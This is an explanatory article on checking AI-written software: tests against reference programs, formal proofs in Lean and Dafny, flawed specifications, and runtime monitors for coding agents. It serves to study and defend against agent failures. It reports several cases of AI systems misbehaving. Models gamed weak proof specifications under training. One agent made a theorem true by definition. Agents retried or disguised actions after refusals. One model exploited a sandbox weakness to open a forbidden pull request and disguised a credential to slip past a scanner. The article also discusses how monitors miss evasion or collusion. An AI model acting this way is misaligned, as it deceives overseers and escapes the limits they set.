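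| Two refunds of $60 on a $100 payment | Can't make partial refunds | Pays both | Nothing, because there is no reference |

The Bun port contained a shared fault like the one in the third row. In the Zig code, a counting mistake could make Bun write one place past the end of a list, and an agent copied the mistake into Rust. A more faithful translation keeps more of the original's faults. This one was found only because the port had also lowered the limit on file names, which made real projects reach the faulty line of code.

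Checking a program against a second reference made by different people can help. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older tool for running JavaScript, so Bun's team also runs Node's tests. Bun 1.4 passes 3,743 of Node's test files, up from 1,450 in version 1.2. If both versions of Bun share a mistake that Node doesn't make, these tests may reveal it.

A comparison can also miss problems if it covers too little. The new compiler's start-up code for Linux was correct and would have passed a test of its behavior, but the code was almost twice the permitted size. A team has to decide in advance whether size, speed and memory use count as part of the result. Even if two programs agree on every tested input, they may differ on others, and ruling that out would take a proof that the programs are equivalent.

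### Checking without a reference

Ports and compilers are unusually easy to check. In a port, developers can consult the old program to settle almost any question about what the new one should do, and the work divides into files that agents can translate and compare separately. A C compiler can be tested against public test suites, other compilers and thousands of existing programs. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a port like Bun's also needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. A team building something new usually has no such suite, and nobody knows the code yet.

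Some people have therefore played down the Bun port, saying the agents had an oracle to compare against. Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks they underrate the port, because AI can produce and refine very complex software "if you can build a verification system". But a new product has no oracle to start from, so building that system is much of the difficulty.

Bun.WebView, a newer feature that lets a program control a web browser, wasn't part of the Bun that Sumner's team released in 2025. Version 1.4.1 fixed a fault that made it hang after a program had opened 64 browser views. Nobody could have learned from an earlier version of Bun that a 65th view should work. Someone had to know that from the feature's purpose and think of opening that many.

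Neither the port nor the compiler can show how well these checks would work on a large new system. The closest measurements are the gaps Zhao and colleagues found between visible and hidden tests. They could find those gaps because their benchmark had reference programs, which a company with a new product might not have.

A team can still create partial references, but only for the parts of a system that have short rules. For the refund service, someone could write a 20-line program that keeps a list of past refunds, adds them up and applies the two rules. It can be slow and handle one payment at a time, because it is only used to produce expected answers for randomly generated requests. The program is short enough for a person to read carefully, and a mismatch between its answers and the real service's would reveal the second $60 refund.

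Another method, *metamorphic testing*, checks whether results relate to each other as they should when nobody knows the exact answer. Refunding $60 and then $30 on a $100 payment should leave the same balance as refunding $30 and then $60. If the balances differ, the service has a fault. But a service that ignores the limit could still pass, so the shop would need to test other relations as well.

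The shop could also have two agents build the service separately and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one agent has made a mistake or the specification is unclear, and a person can decide which. But if both agents misread a rule in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

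## Can AI-written software be proved correct?

Tests and comparisons show how a program behaves on the inputs somebody tried. *Formal verification* covers every permitted input at once, with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. It takes four things:

- a specification in logic, which has one exact meaning
- the code
- a proof that the code meets the specification
- a checker, which accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic

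An agent can write the proof as well as the code. Nobody has to trust the agent or read its proof, because a proof checker rejects proofs with gaps. People do have to trust the checker, so its designers try to keep it small. In Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, the checker is a short program called the kernel. Lean (2026), a talk from the project, lists independent kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself. A false proof would have to exploit a mistake in every kernel to pass them all.

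*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) traces the idea of proving software correct to the 1960s. In proof assistants such as Lean, the author directs the proof and the software checks each step. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, the author attaches specifications to ordinary-looking code and an automatic solver handles the routine logic. Both approaches have been slow. Published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and large ones took experts years, so people mostly reserved formal verification for critical components such as operating-system kernels and cryptography. If AI agents can write the proofs, verification could take much less human effort.

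### A contract for refunds

In a language like Dafny, the specification of a function is called its contract. Here is a simplified one for the function that enforces the limit on total refunds, with amounts in whole cents:

```
method Refund(amount)
  requires amount > 0 and refunded <= paid
  ensures  refunded <= paid
{
  if refunded + amount <= paid {
    refunded := refunded + amount
  }
}
```

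The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold before the function runs. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The code between the braces adds the amount to the refunded total only if the new total stays within what the customer paid.

Write P for the amount paid, R for the total refunded before the call and a for the new request. The solver has to prove one statement for each path through the code:

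- If the service pays: from R ≤ P and R + a ≤ P, it follows that R + a ≤ P.
- If it refuses: from R ≤ P and R + a > P, it follows that R ≤ P.

Both are true for all numbers, since each conclusion repeats one of the assumptions. The checker accepts the function without running it once.

Now suppose the agent reuses the old check, which ignores earlier refunds. The condition in the code becomes `amount <= paid`, and the statement for the paying path becomes:

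- From R ≤ P and a ≤ P, it follows that R + a ≤ P.

This is false. With P = $100, R = $60 and a = $60, both assumptions hold but the new total is $120. No proof exists, so the checker can't accept the function. Many tools will also show the values that break it.

The proof about one call also covers any number of calls. A new payment starts with R = 0, which is within the limit, and each call that starts within the limit ends within it. By induction, R can never exceed P. A condition that every operation preserves, like R ≤ P here, is called an *invariant*.

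A proof can fail even when the code is correct. The solver may run out of time, the specification may be wrong, or the proof may need an intermediate fact that nobody has supplied. Finding those facts is much of the work of verifying larger programs.

### From single functions to whole projects

In 2025, AI systems could barely write small functions and prove them correct. CLEVER is a set of 161 short programming problems in Lean. For each one, an AI system must turn an English description into a formal specification, prove that it is equivalent to a human-written reference specification, write the code, and prove the code correct. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested newer agents on the same problems, and the best completed 59. These agents also had better tools and more time than the original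 ten minutes, so the improvement isn't all due to better models. Flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures.

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) moved from single functions to whole projects in *Vero*. They translated parts of 43 real code repositories into Lean, including cryptographic code, a blockchain deposit contract and widely used Python libraries. Each project spans several modules, and together they have 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent had 90 minutes per project. In the main test, it wrote both the code and the proofs. In a version that looks easier, it was given working code and only had to prove it correct.

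| Agent | Completed, code and proofs | Completed, proofs only | Specifications proved, code and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | 87% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 60% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 | 65% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47% |

No agent completed the other ten projects in either version. A project counts as complete only when the agent has proved every specification. This rule is fair because the code may violate a specification that the agent has not proved.

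The best agent proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 63% of the projects. Its failures were clustered. If they had been spread at random, it would have had about a 0.02% chance (0.87⁶³) of proving all 63 specifications in an average project. In one project, which checks security certificates, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 112 of 119 specifications, and all four agents failed on the remaining seven in both versions of the test.

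### Why are whole projects harder?

The difficulty in these proofs comes from facts that many of them share and that no single function establishes. Ye and colleagues found that a specification wasn't much harder to prove merely because it referred to another module or to several functions.

Suppose one module of the refund service keeps a running total for each payment, and another keeps a list of the individual refunds. The code checks the running total because that is quick, but the shop's rule is that the refunds on the list may never add up to more than P. To prove that the code follows the rule, an agent needs to know that the running total always equals the sum of the list. This isn't written in the rule or the code, so the agent has to think of it, write it down and prove that every function that records, corrects or cancels a refund keeps it true. If the function for cancelling refunds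 lowers the total but leaves the refund on the list, the proof fails at that function, even though the refund function hasn't changed.

One Vero project, a blockchain program that works like a piggy bank, shows the same difficulty clearly. All four agents, in both versions of the test, proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed on the other six. The 17 are rules about a single operation, for example that only the owner can smash the bank. The other six are rules about every state the system can reach through any series of operations, for example that the recorded balance matches the money held. To prove those, an agent must find an invariant and show that every operation preserves it.

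Proofs also build on one another. Agents prove small helper facts, then use them to prove larger ones. Ye and colleagues measured how long these chains were in the best agent's solutions, then looked at how the other runs did on the same specifications. Agents writing both code and proofs succeeded 84% of the time when a specification needed no helper, but 51% of the time when it needed a chain of four or more. In the 82 runs that completed a project, helpers made up more than 70% of the typical proof. An agent that works on each specification separately has to prove the same facts repeatedly, or gets stuck when a shared fact is missing.

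A change in one place can undo work elsewhere. In seven of the 344 runs, a module that didn't compile reduced the whole project's score to zero. One of these runs was on a project where Claude Opus 4.8 had proved 116 of 127 specifications when it was given working code.

Agents that could choose their own code sometimes made the proof easier by choosing a simpler algorithm. In one project, the program assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference version uses a well-known fast method in 409 lines. Three of the four agents replaced it with 164 lines that try every possible assignment and keep the cheapest. They proved all 19 specifications this way, whereas nobody could prove more than 12 for the fast version. The simple version is correct, and the specifications had no speed requirement, but it is too slow to use in practice. With just 20 workers and 20 jobs, it would have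 to check about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments.

These results probably understate what agents can do now. The weaker agents were still writing proofs when their 90 minutes ended, and developers have released stronger models since. But Vero leaves out most programs that do several things at once, which are common in business software and hard to reason about.

### What did the checker accept?

A report that "99% of programs verified" may mean very little, because the checker proves only what the specification requires. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They reproduced another team's method, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny checks it, and a tool translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%) that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

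The researchers then looked for postconditions in the accepted programs, and 94.7% had none. For those, Dafny had shown, for example, that the program finishes and never reads past the end of a list, but not that its answer is right. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that didn't refer to anything in a separate specification, and only 1.9% had one that did. That last share stayed between 1.9% and 2.7% on two harder sets of tasks.

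Vempaty and colleagues warn that a proof without a reference isn't necessarily empty, because a model can write a good postcondition directly in the code, as in the refund contract above. A proof with a reference can still be empty, since the specification it points to might be true of every program. The 94.7% without any postcondition is therefore a better measure of the problem than the 98.1% without a reference, though it comes from one model and one style of prompt. Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the original method, because the example in its prompt had no postcondition and the model copied that pattern.

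For comparison, the researchers used their own system, which rejects any component that isn't tied to a separate specification and translates the finished programs into Rust. Of 1,080 fully verified programs on one set of tasks, 124 (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but the translation into Rust, the code that connects a program to its tests, or the tests could also have caused failures. The study didn't separate these causes.

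Of 1,316 programs in the second set that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed a stricter group of checks that includes testing the specification itself. This suggests that the specifications were often weak even when the programs worked.

Contracts for the refund service show how an accepted proof can leave room for bad code:

| What the contract requires | An unwanted program that meets it |
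|---|---|
| Nothing after the call | Pays every request |
| The refunded total isn't negative | Pays every request |
| The refunded total is at most the amount paid | Refuses every request |
| The service pays, and records the payment, exactly when the new total is within the amount paid | Pays $900 without a manager's approval |
| The same, but refunds above $500 also need approval | Pays two refunds of $450 without approval |

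The contract in the third row is the short one from the start of this section. It protects the shop's money, but a service that never refunds anyone would satisfy it. Whether the last row describes a fault depends on what the shop wants.

Models find such gaps when training rewards them for it. Tan trained a small model by rewarding it whenever Dafny accepted its program, and rewarding it slightly for code that only compiled. Its average score on unseen tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58. Tan read a sample of the programs and found that some of the success came from weak specifications. One task required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. After Tan removed tasks with poor specifications, the best score on unseen tasks was 0.25.

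An agent can also get a proof accepted by adding assumptions. Lean allows an author to leave a gap or declare a new assumption, and the file still compiles. Ye and colleagues therefore accept only proofs that rest on Lean's three standard assumptions, and they rejected 368 results under this rule. Most of these used a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts its answer without having the kernel check it. The claims may well be true, but their proofs depend on the whole compiler and not just the small kernel.

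The most troubling example comes from the development of Vero. An agent had to write a function that finds the cost of the cheapest path through a network. For the proof, it defined the function as "the lowest cost, if a path exists", which made the theorem true by definition. It then attached a real algorithm for the computer to run. The program gave the right answer in tests on 20,440 generated networks, but the proof did not cover the algorithm that was running. Vero now rejects this construction. A team that receives a proof from an agent should use a tool to list the proof's assumptions and confirm that the function in the theorem is the one that will run.

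### How can anyone check a specification?

A team can test code against a specification, but it has no higher document to test the specification against. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only oracle for the specification. Finding an oracle was already a problem for tests, and a proof only moves that problem to the specification. There are still ways to find mistakes in the specification.

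One way to check a specification is to run examples through it before any code exists. Suppose a customer paid $100, has already been refunded $60, and requests another $60. The software should refuse, so a good specification accepts "refuse" and rejects "pay". A specification that limits each refund separately accepts "pay", and the example reveals that mistake. Wrong answers matter as much as right ones in these tests, because a specification that accepts everything passes any test made only of right answers. Researchers use the terms soundness and completeness for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, but they disagree about which term means which.

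Lahiri describes a case in which this caught a mistake that experts had missed. GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the common elements. The fix was to change "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" to "if and only if".

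In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to measure how well models write specifications. They asked models to write only the specification for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Then they converted each specification into a program and ran it on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51% to 58%, and often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

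In an example from the same work, a program must find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. One faulty specification requires only that the number occur at the place returned. In a search for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it would accept the last 20 instead of the first. A proof based on this specification could certify a program that gives the wrong answer every time the number it is looking for repeats.

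Asking another model to judge the specification is easier but less reliable. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, an AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. The same concern applies to another result from Sosso and colleagues, in which the agents produced specifications judged valid for up to 98.8% of CLEVER's problems, which were simpler. These judgements came mainly from the agents themselves, although the researchers inspected the best agent's work.

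A *counterexample* shows that a specification and a program disagree, and a person then decides which is wrong. According to the specification in one Vero project, combining two strings of bits gives a result as long as the first. That is false when the second is shorter, so an agent could disprove it. The specification mistakenly omitted the requirement that the strings have equal lengths.

An agent may even be able to prove that no program could meet the specification. For example, if the refund rules required the service to pay a $500 refund without approval but also required approval for any refund of $500 or more, no code could satisfy both. Human reviewers had missed a conflict of this kind in Vero. One rule required a decoding function to recognise the character "=" as padding, while another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". Agents working on the project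 proved that the two rules contradict each other.

Vero lets agents submit such proofs, which uncovered 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 projects. Most had been mistranslated or were missing conditions, and the researchers repaired them before the evaluation. The proofs showed that the specifications were faulty but not how to correct them, and the researchers' first attempt to repair one group was wrong. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a specification that is possible to meet but still wrong.

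A contradiction in the precondition is more dangerous, because it makes proofs easier. If the refund contract required `refunded > paid and refunded <= paid` before the call, no call could meet it. Every statement about what happens after the call would then be trivially true, so the checker would accept any code. A team can guard against this by finding at least one ordinary request that meets the precondition, such as a first refund of $60 on a $100 payment.

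The audit of CLEVER shows how many errors human readers can miss. Sosso and colleagues' agents found that 80 of the benchmark's 161 reference specifications, all written by people, were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed every finding and accepted them all. In 48 of the 80, the writer had mistranslated the requirement into Lean, most often by using "and" instead of "if … then". For the refund service, the approval rule should read "if the amount is above $500, a manager has approved it". The version "the amount is above $500 and a manager has approved it" also looks plausible to a hurried reader, but it forbids every refund of $500 or less.

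Most of the other errors came from misunderstanding the English description. In 13 further problems, the description allowed a reading that differed from the reference, so an agent could write a defensible specification and still fail.

Trying to prove the code correct did not reliably expose these errors. When Claude wrote programs for the flawed specifications, it reported the flaw in roughly half of the cases, and in 34 others it produced a program with a valid proof that it met the flawed specification. The agents found more faults by writing their own specification from the description and comparing it with the reference. A team can do the same by having two people or agents formalise the same rules separately, then checking whether the results are equivalent. Someone who knows what the rules are for can then review any differences.

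That person may not be able to read logic. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, asks about examples instead. It looks for inputs on which different versions of the code give different results, and asks the user which result is right. For the shop, it might ask whether the service should refuse or pay $40 when a customer has $40 left to refund and requests $50. The written rules don't settle this, but a support manager can answer in seconds. In a study with 15 professional developers, they correctly judged 84% of the AI-written code when they used TiCoder, up from 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so the gain may differ on a large system.

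A specification is useful even without a proof. The refund service could evaluate `refunded <= paid` after every request and stop if the condition is false. Lahiri reports that checks of this kind written by language models caught about one in eight of the bugs in a large collection of real Java bugs.

### Proved software in use

The best-known software that AI has both written and proved is a version of zlib, a widely used data compression library. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that in early 2026 a general-purpose model converted zlib from C to Lean, that the Lean version passed zlib's test suite, and that the model then proved a central property of the code. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and so not a neutral source, but anyone with the files can run the proof checker. kirancodes, in *who watches the watchers*, writes that ten agents did the work on their own. According to a talk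 summary from AI Engineer (2026), the conversion took about a week and the proof is 32,000 lines long.

The theorem says that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, if data is smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes

The theorem holds for every compression level and every file under one gibibyte, which is more cases than any test suite could try. The plain requirement that decompression should undo compression doesn't mention the size limit, so someone who read only that summary would think the guarantee was wider than it is. A later version of the theorem, in the Lean project's June talk, replaces the fixed limit with a maximum that the caller chooses.

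The equation doesn't guarantee compression, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't limit the program's running time or memory use. It covers only files that the program's own compressor produced, so it doesn't establish what happens with a damaged file or one that an attacker has prepared. Evidence on those points has to come from other theorems or from tests.

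The zlib conversion is strong evidence that agents can prove something useful about real code, but it doesn't show how that code performs in a product. Most AI-written software has no proof at all. In February, de Moura (2026) asked in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* whether AI could prove that the C compiler written by Claude agents was correct, and answered "Not yet."

Companies rely on verified software that grew out of specialists' work. Tan's examples include Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for writing rules about who may access what, which Cloudflare and MongoDB also use. Its specification is in Lean, but the production version is in Rust, and Amazon tests the two against each other extensively. This arrangement is sensible because the production code can be fast and the Lean version easy to reason about, but it means that confidence in the running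 program rests partly on tests.

Every proof about software has a boundary of this kind. The refund proof concerns a number called `refunded` in an idealised program, and the shop cares about money leaving a bank account. Between the two lie several assumptions:

| The proof assumes that | How this could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker is correct | A bug in it lets through a false proof |
| The compiler preserves the meaning of the code | The program that runs behaves differently from the one in the proof |
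| Whole numbers can be as large as necessary | The production system stores totals in a field with a maximum |
| The database keeps the latest total | Staff restore yesterday's backup, which lacks today's refunds |
| Nothing else sends refunds | An old script pays customers without updating the total |
| The payment company pays each refund once | A connection drops, and the service sends the same refund again |
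| Requests run one at a time | Two simultaneous requests both read the old total |
| The hardware works | A memory error changes a stored amount |

Some of these can become part of the proof. For example, a team can use fixed-size numbers in the specification and prove that the total never exceeds the maximum. Others are outside the shop's control, so they need tests before release and monitoring afterwards. The checker is probably the smallest worry on the list, because several independent programs can check the same proof. An old script that pays customers directly is a more serious problem, because it would break the guarantee from the first day.

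For now, a proof makes most sense for a small piece of code that must follow a short rule and whose failure would do serious harm. The code that enforces the refund limit fits this description, but the page that displays a customer's refund history probably doesn't. The shop can also make the proof more useful by sending every refund through the proved function and giving no other program permission to pay refunds.

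## How are coding agents monitored while they work?

A proof about the refund code can't show what the agent did while writing it, such as using the live database's password to test refunds on real payments. A person or an automated system has to watch the agent work to catch this kind of behavior before it does damage.

Developers rarely monitor coding agents themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who followed a run mostly just glanced at it.

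They did more oversight before and after the run than during it. Some listed things the agent must never delete, many agreed a plan with it first, and they split large jobs into small ones. They talked about reviewing the finished work more than any other kind of oversight. During a run, some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long session. Two said that correcting an agent partway through was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

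Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that watching live seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and the agent finished quickly. But the interviews took place in July and August 2025, and some agents now work on one task for hours or days. No developer can watch for that long, or watch ten agents at once, so companies have begun to use runtime monitors instead.

### What can a monitor see?

A monitor may get one kind of information about the agent's work or several. One of the most useful is the *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. Here is what each kind could reveal if the shop's agent has orders to use only the test database:

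| The monitor sees | It could notice | It could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | A command that opens the live database | What a script does, if the command gives only its name |
| File changes | The live password in a new test script | Anything the agent does without changing a file |
| Network requests | A connection to the live database's address | Whether the developer had allowed it |
| Chain of thought | A plan to use the live database because the test one is down | Plans the agent doesn't write down |
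| The whole trajectory | The order, the failed connection and the live trials, in sequence | Anything done outside the recorded session |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor that sees only an agent's actions would catch many highly destructive ones. It has more trouble with quiet misbehaviour. Deliberately poor work looks much like an honest mistake, and the difference may show only in the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

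The agent's written reasoning isn't a reliable record, though. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that about 10% of the time the agent is wrong about why it did something, and very confident about it. A monitor should therefore compare what the agent wrote with what it did.

### Before, during or after an action

A monitor that checks each command before it runs can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait. If a session has 400 commands and each check takes three seconds, the checks add 20 minutes. A monitor that follows the session as it happens causes less delay and can pause the agent, though some harmful commands may have run by then. Checking afterwards doesn't slow the agent and gives the monitor the full record of the session, but it can only limit the damage.

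OpenAI's Codex reduces the delay by checking only some commands. The agent works in a sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach. When the agent tries to run certain commands outside the sandbox, a feature called Auto-review uses a second model to judge whether they are safe. If the second model refuses a command, it tells the agent not to try anything similar. If 12 of the 400 commands need this check, the wait falls from 20 minutes to 36 seconds.

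Some agents keep trying after a refusal. OpenAI tested two models in situations where Auto-review had just refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, never did. When the surrounding system instead gave a warning such as "access denied", Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards. Even so, a monitor should look closely at whatever an agent does after a refusal.

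### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

The shop could enforce its order with a fixed rule that blocks every connection to the live database's address. Such a rule runs almost instantly, costs almost nothing, and gives the same result every time. But it covers only the cases its author thought of. If last night's backup, which contains real customers' names, is stored at a different address, the rule won't stop the agent from opening it.

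A model reading the session could recognise the names as customer data without a rule about backups, but it takes longer, costs money for each check and is sometimes wrong. The two methods work well together, with fixed rules for the few things an agent must never do and a model for cases that depend on context.

In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in coverage, although their monitor is meant to help agents finish tasks, not keep them within their permissions. They first tried an existing monitor that uses fixed rules to spot patterns such as an agent repeating the same actions. The agent failed 152 of 300 bug-fixing tasks, and in 35 of those failures no rule triggered. In these cases the agent had edited the wrong part of the program, written faulty logic or repaired only part of the bug, and its sequence of actions looked normal.

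They then had a model read the session at regular intervals. Of 155 tasks that the agent had failed on its own, it solved about 24% when the monitor checked every three steps and 14% when it checked every 15. On the tasks it could already solve, frequent checks mainly added cost. Cadence therefore changes the interval as it goes:

1. The monitor makes its first check at step five, before the agent's next action runs.
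2. If the work is going reasonably well, the action goes ahead and the monitor adds some advice. The next check comes seven steps later, then nine, up to a maximum of 20.
3. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the action, explains why and asks for another. The interval goes back to five.

So a session that starts well has checks at steps 5, 12 and 21. If the check at step 21 finds a serious problem, the next is at step 26.

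With GPT-5.2 as the monitor, the gain depended heavily on the agent's model:

| Agent's model | Solved alone | Solved with Cadence | Tokens per task, alone | Tokens per task, with Cadence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0% | 42.3% | 1.42 million | 1.03 million |
| Qwen3-Coder | 37.7% | 52.7% | 0.83 million | 0.96 million |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.3% | 53.0% | 0.35 million | 0.46 million |

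Monitoring reduced the total number of tokens used with the weakest agent, because that agent wasted so many steps when unmonitored. For GPT-5-mini, monitoring took about 31% more tokens for a gain of under five percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to its shorter sessions, which leave fewer chances to intervene. Another likely reason is that GPT-5.2 is much stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so some of the "monitoring" may amount to giving programming hints to a weaker model. The study doesn't compare this with giving GPT-5.2 the whole task.

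Wang and colleagues examined 284 tasks that agents failed under Cadence and attributed 58% of the failures to the monitor, which had misdiagnosed the fault, given poor advice or made its first check too late.

Cadence wouldn't protect the shop's customers, because its monitor looks for signs that the agent is stuck or drifting from its task. An agent that switches to the live database when the test one is down might appear to be making good progress. A team that also cares about permissions has to specify them for the monitor.

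### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a monitor to look for that second kind of problem in its employees' sessions with coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the March 2026 version. Monitoring is especially important here because these agents can reach company systems, read the code of the safeguards that apply to them and in some cases try to change that code.

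GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole session after it ends, including messages, reasoning, commands and results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with company rules, then assigns the session a category and a severity level. Employees see only the sessions that look suspicious, which also limits how much of their colleagues' work they read. The monitor reviews the session and alerts people within 30 minutes of its end, so a harmful command may have finished long before anyone hears of it.

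Severity levels keep the number of cases for people to investigate manageable. The Astra system card describes a similar scale from 0 to 4. Low levels cover behaviour such as exaggerating what the agent has achieved. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 means the behaviour appears to belong to a broader harmful plan. In a simulation that OpenAI ran with Astra, 13.6% of coding tasks got a flag at level 1 or 2, which is too many for people to investigate, but only 0.06% got one at level 3 or above.

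In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised an alert of moderate severity, many because staff were provoking bad behaviour to test the system. No real session reached the highest severity. In one case, an agent got an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it, including disguising its actions, before settling on an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own standing instructions had encouraged the workarounds. Rewriting them made such incidents rarer but didn't end them.

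The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic from employees' coding sessions, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. However, OpenAI disclosed in August that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

When OpenAI published the design, some readers objected that a model might not report misconduct by a similar model. A researcher who works on the system agreed that this risk needs monitoring, and said that several monitors, some of them older models, read each session. He said he still preferred the most capable model as the main monitor because the misbehaviour seen so far came mostly from agents focusing too much on finishing the task. That choice is reasonable for overeager agents, but it would be a poor one if two copies of a model ever cooperated to hide something. The March results can't rule this out, because a successful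 cover-up would leave no alert.

Another objection was that OpenAI's evidence doesn't show how well the monitor would detect an agent that tried to stay hidden. The monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported, as well as others they had missed, but employees mostly report what they happen to notice, so this shows only that it finds conspicuous cases. The researcher replied that an agent would first have to plan its evasion, and that the monitor should see the plan because the models revealed a lot in their reasoning and had little control over it. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in everyday use. Measuring this takes tests with planted misbehaviour. The monitor got a perfect score on one such test, but the conditions were easier than in real work.

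### When each step looks harmless

A longer session gives an agent more chances to reach a forbidden result by acceptable steps. An agent at the refund shop might do this:

1. Read a settings file to find out why the test database isn't responding.
2. Write a script that can send refunds to any database.
3. Run the script with an address from the settings file.
4. Delete the script.

Programmers do each of these four things every day, so a check that evaluates them one at a time might allow them all. A monitor that also has access to the instruction to use only the test database, and to the address the agent chose, can detect that the agent is testing on real payments.

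OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

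In another case, a scanner detected a login credential in a request and blocked the model. The model disguised the credential to get past the scanner and gave that reason in its comments and reasoning. The scanner checked one request at a time and didn't take those remarks into account.

OpenAI stopped internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops. When the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, because it had been losing track of them.

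To test the changes, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was an unjustified attempt to log in to other employees' machines, which a bank might rate as more severe. The model behaves a little differently each time, so it may not have repeated the original misconduct in every rerun.

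OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the first few weeks. The blogger thezvi welcomed the pause but compared repeatedly fixing the latest problem to sitting on a time bomb. The replay test doesn't address this criticism, because all its situations came from failures OpenAI already knew about. Letting the user decide also has a weakness, because the user wants the task finished and, after many false alarms, may approve an alert without reading it.

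### Why rare misbehaviour produces so many false alarms

False alarms are hard to avoid when almost every session is harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10 million sessions contain serious misconduct. A monitor finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

- true alerts = 90% × 100 = 90
- false alerts = 0.1% × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- precision = 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

The monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless sessions, but more than 99% of its alerts are false. At 15 minutes per alert, people would need about 2,500 hours to review them all.

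A second monitor can check the alerts from the first. Suppose it also recognises 90% of the real cases, wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first monitor:

| | Sessions with misconduct | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Flagged by both | 81 | about 100 |

About 45% of the alerts are now correct, and people can review all of them in 45 hours. However, the two monitors together miss 19 of the 100 real cases. The first fails to flag ten, so the second never checks them, and the second wrongly dismisses nine more. A team should therefore make the first monitor sensitive and leave most of the sorting to the second.

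Checking in two stages also saves money. If a quick check costs one cent and a thorough one costs a dollar, thorough checks of all 10 million sessions would cost $10 million. A quick check of every session, followed by a thorough check of the 10,090 alerts, would cost about $110,000.

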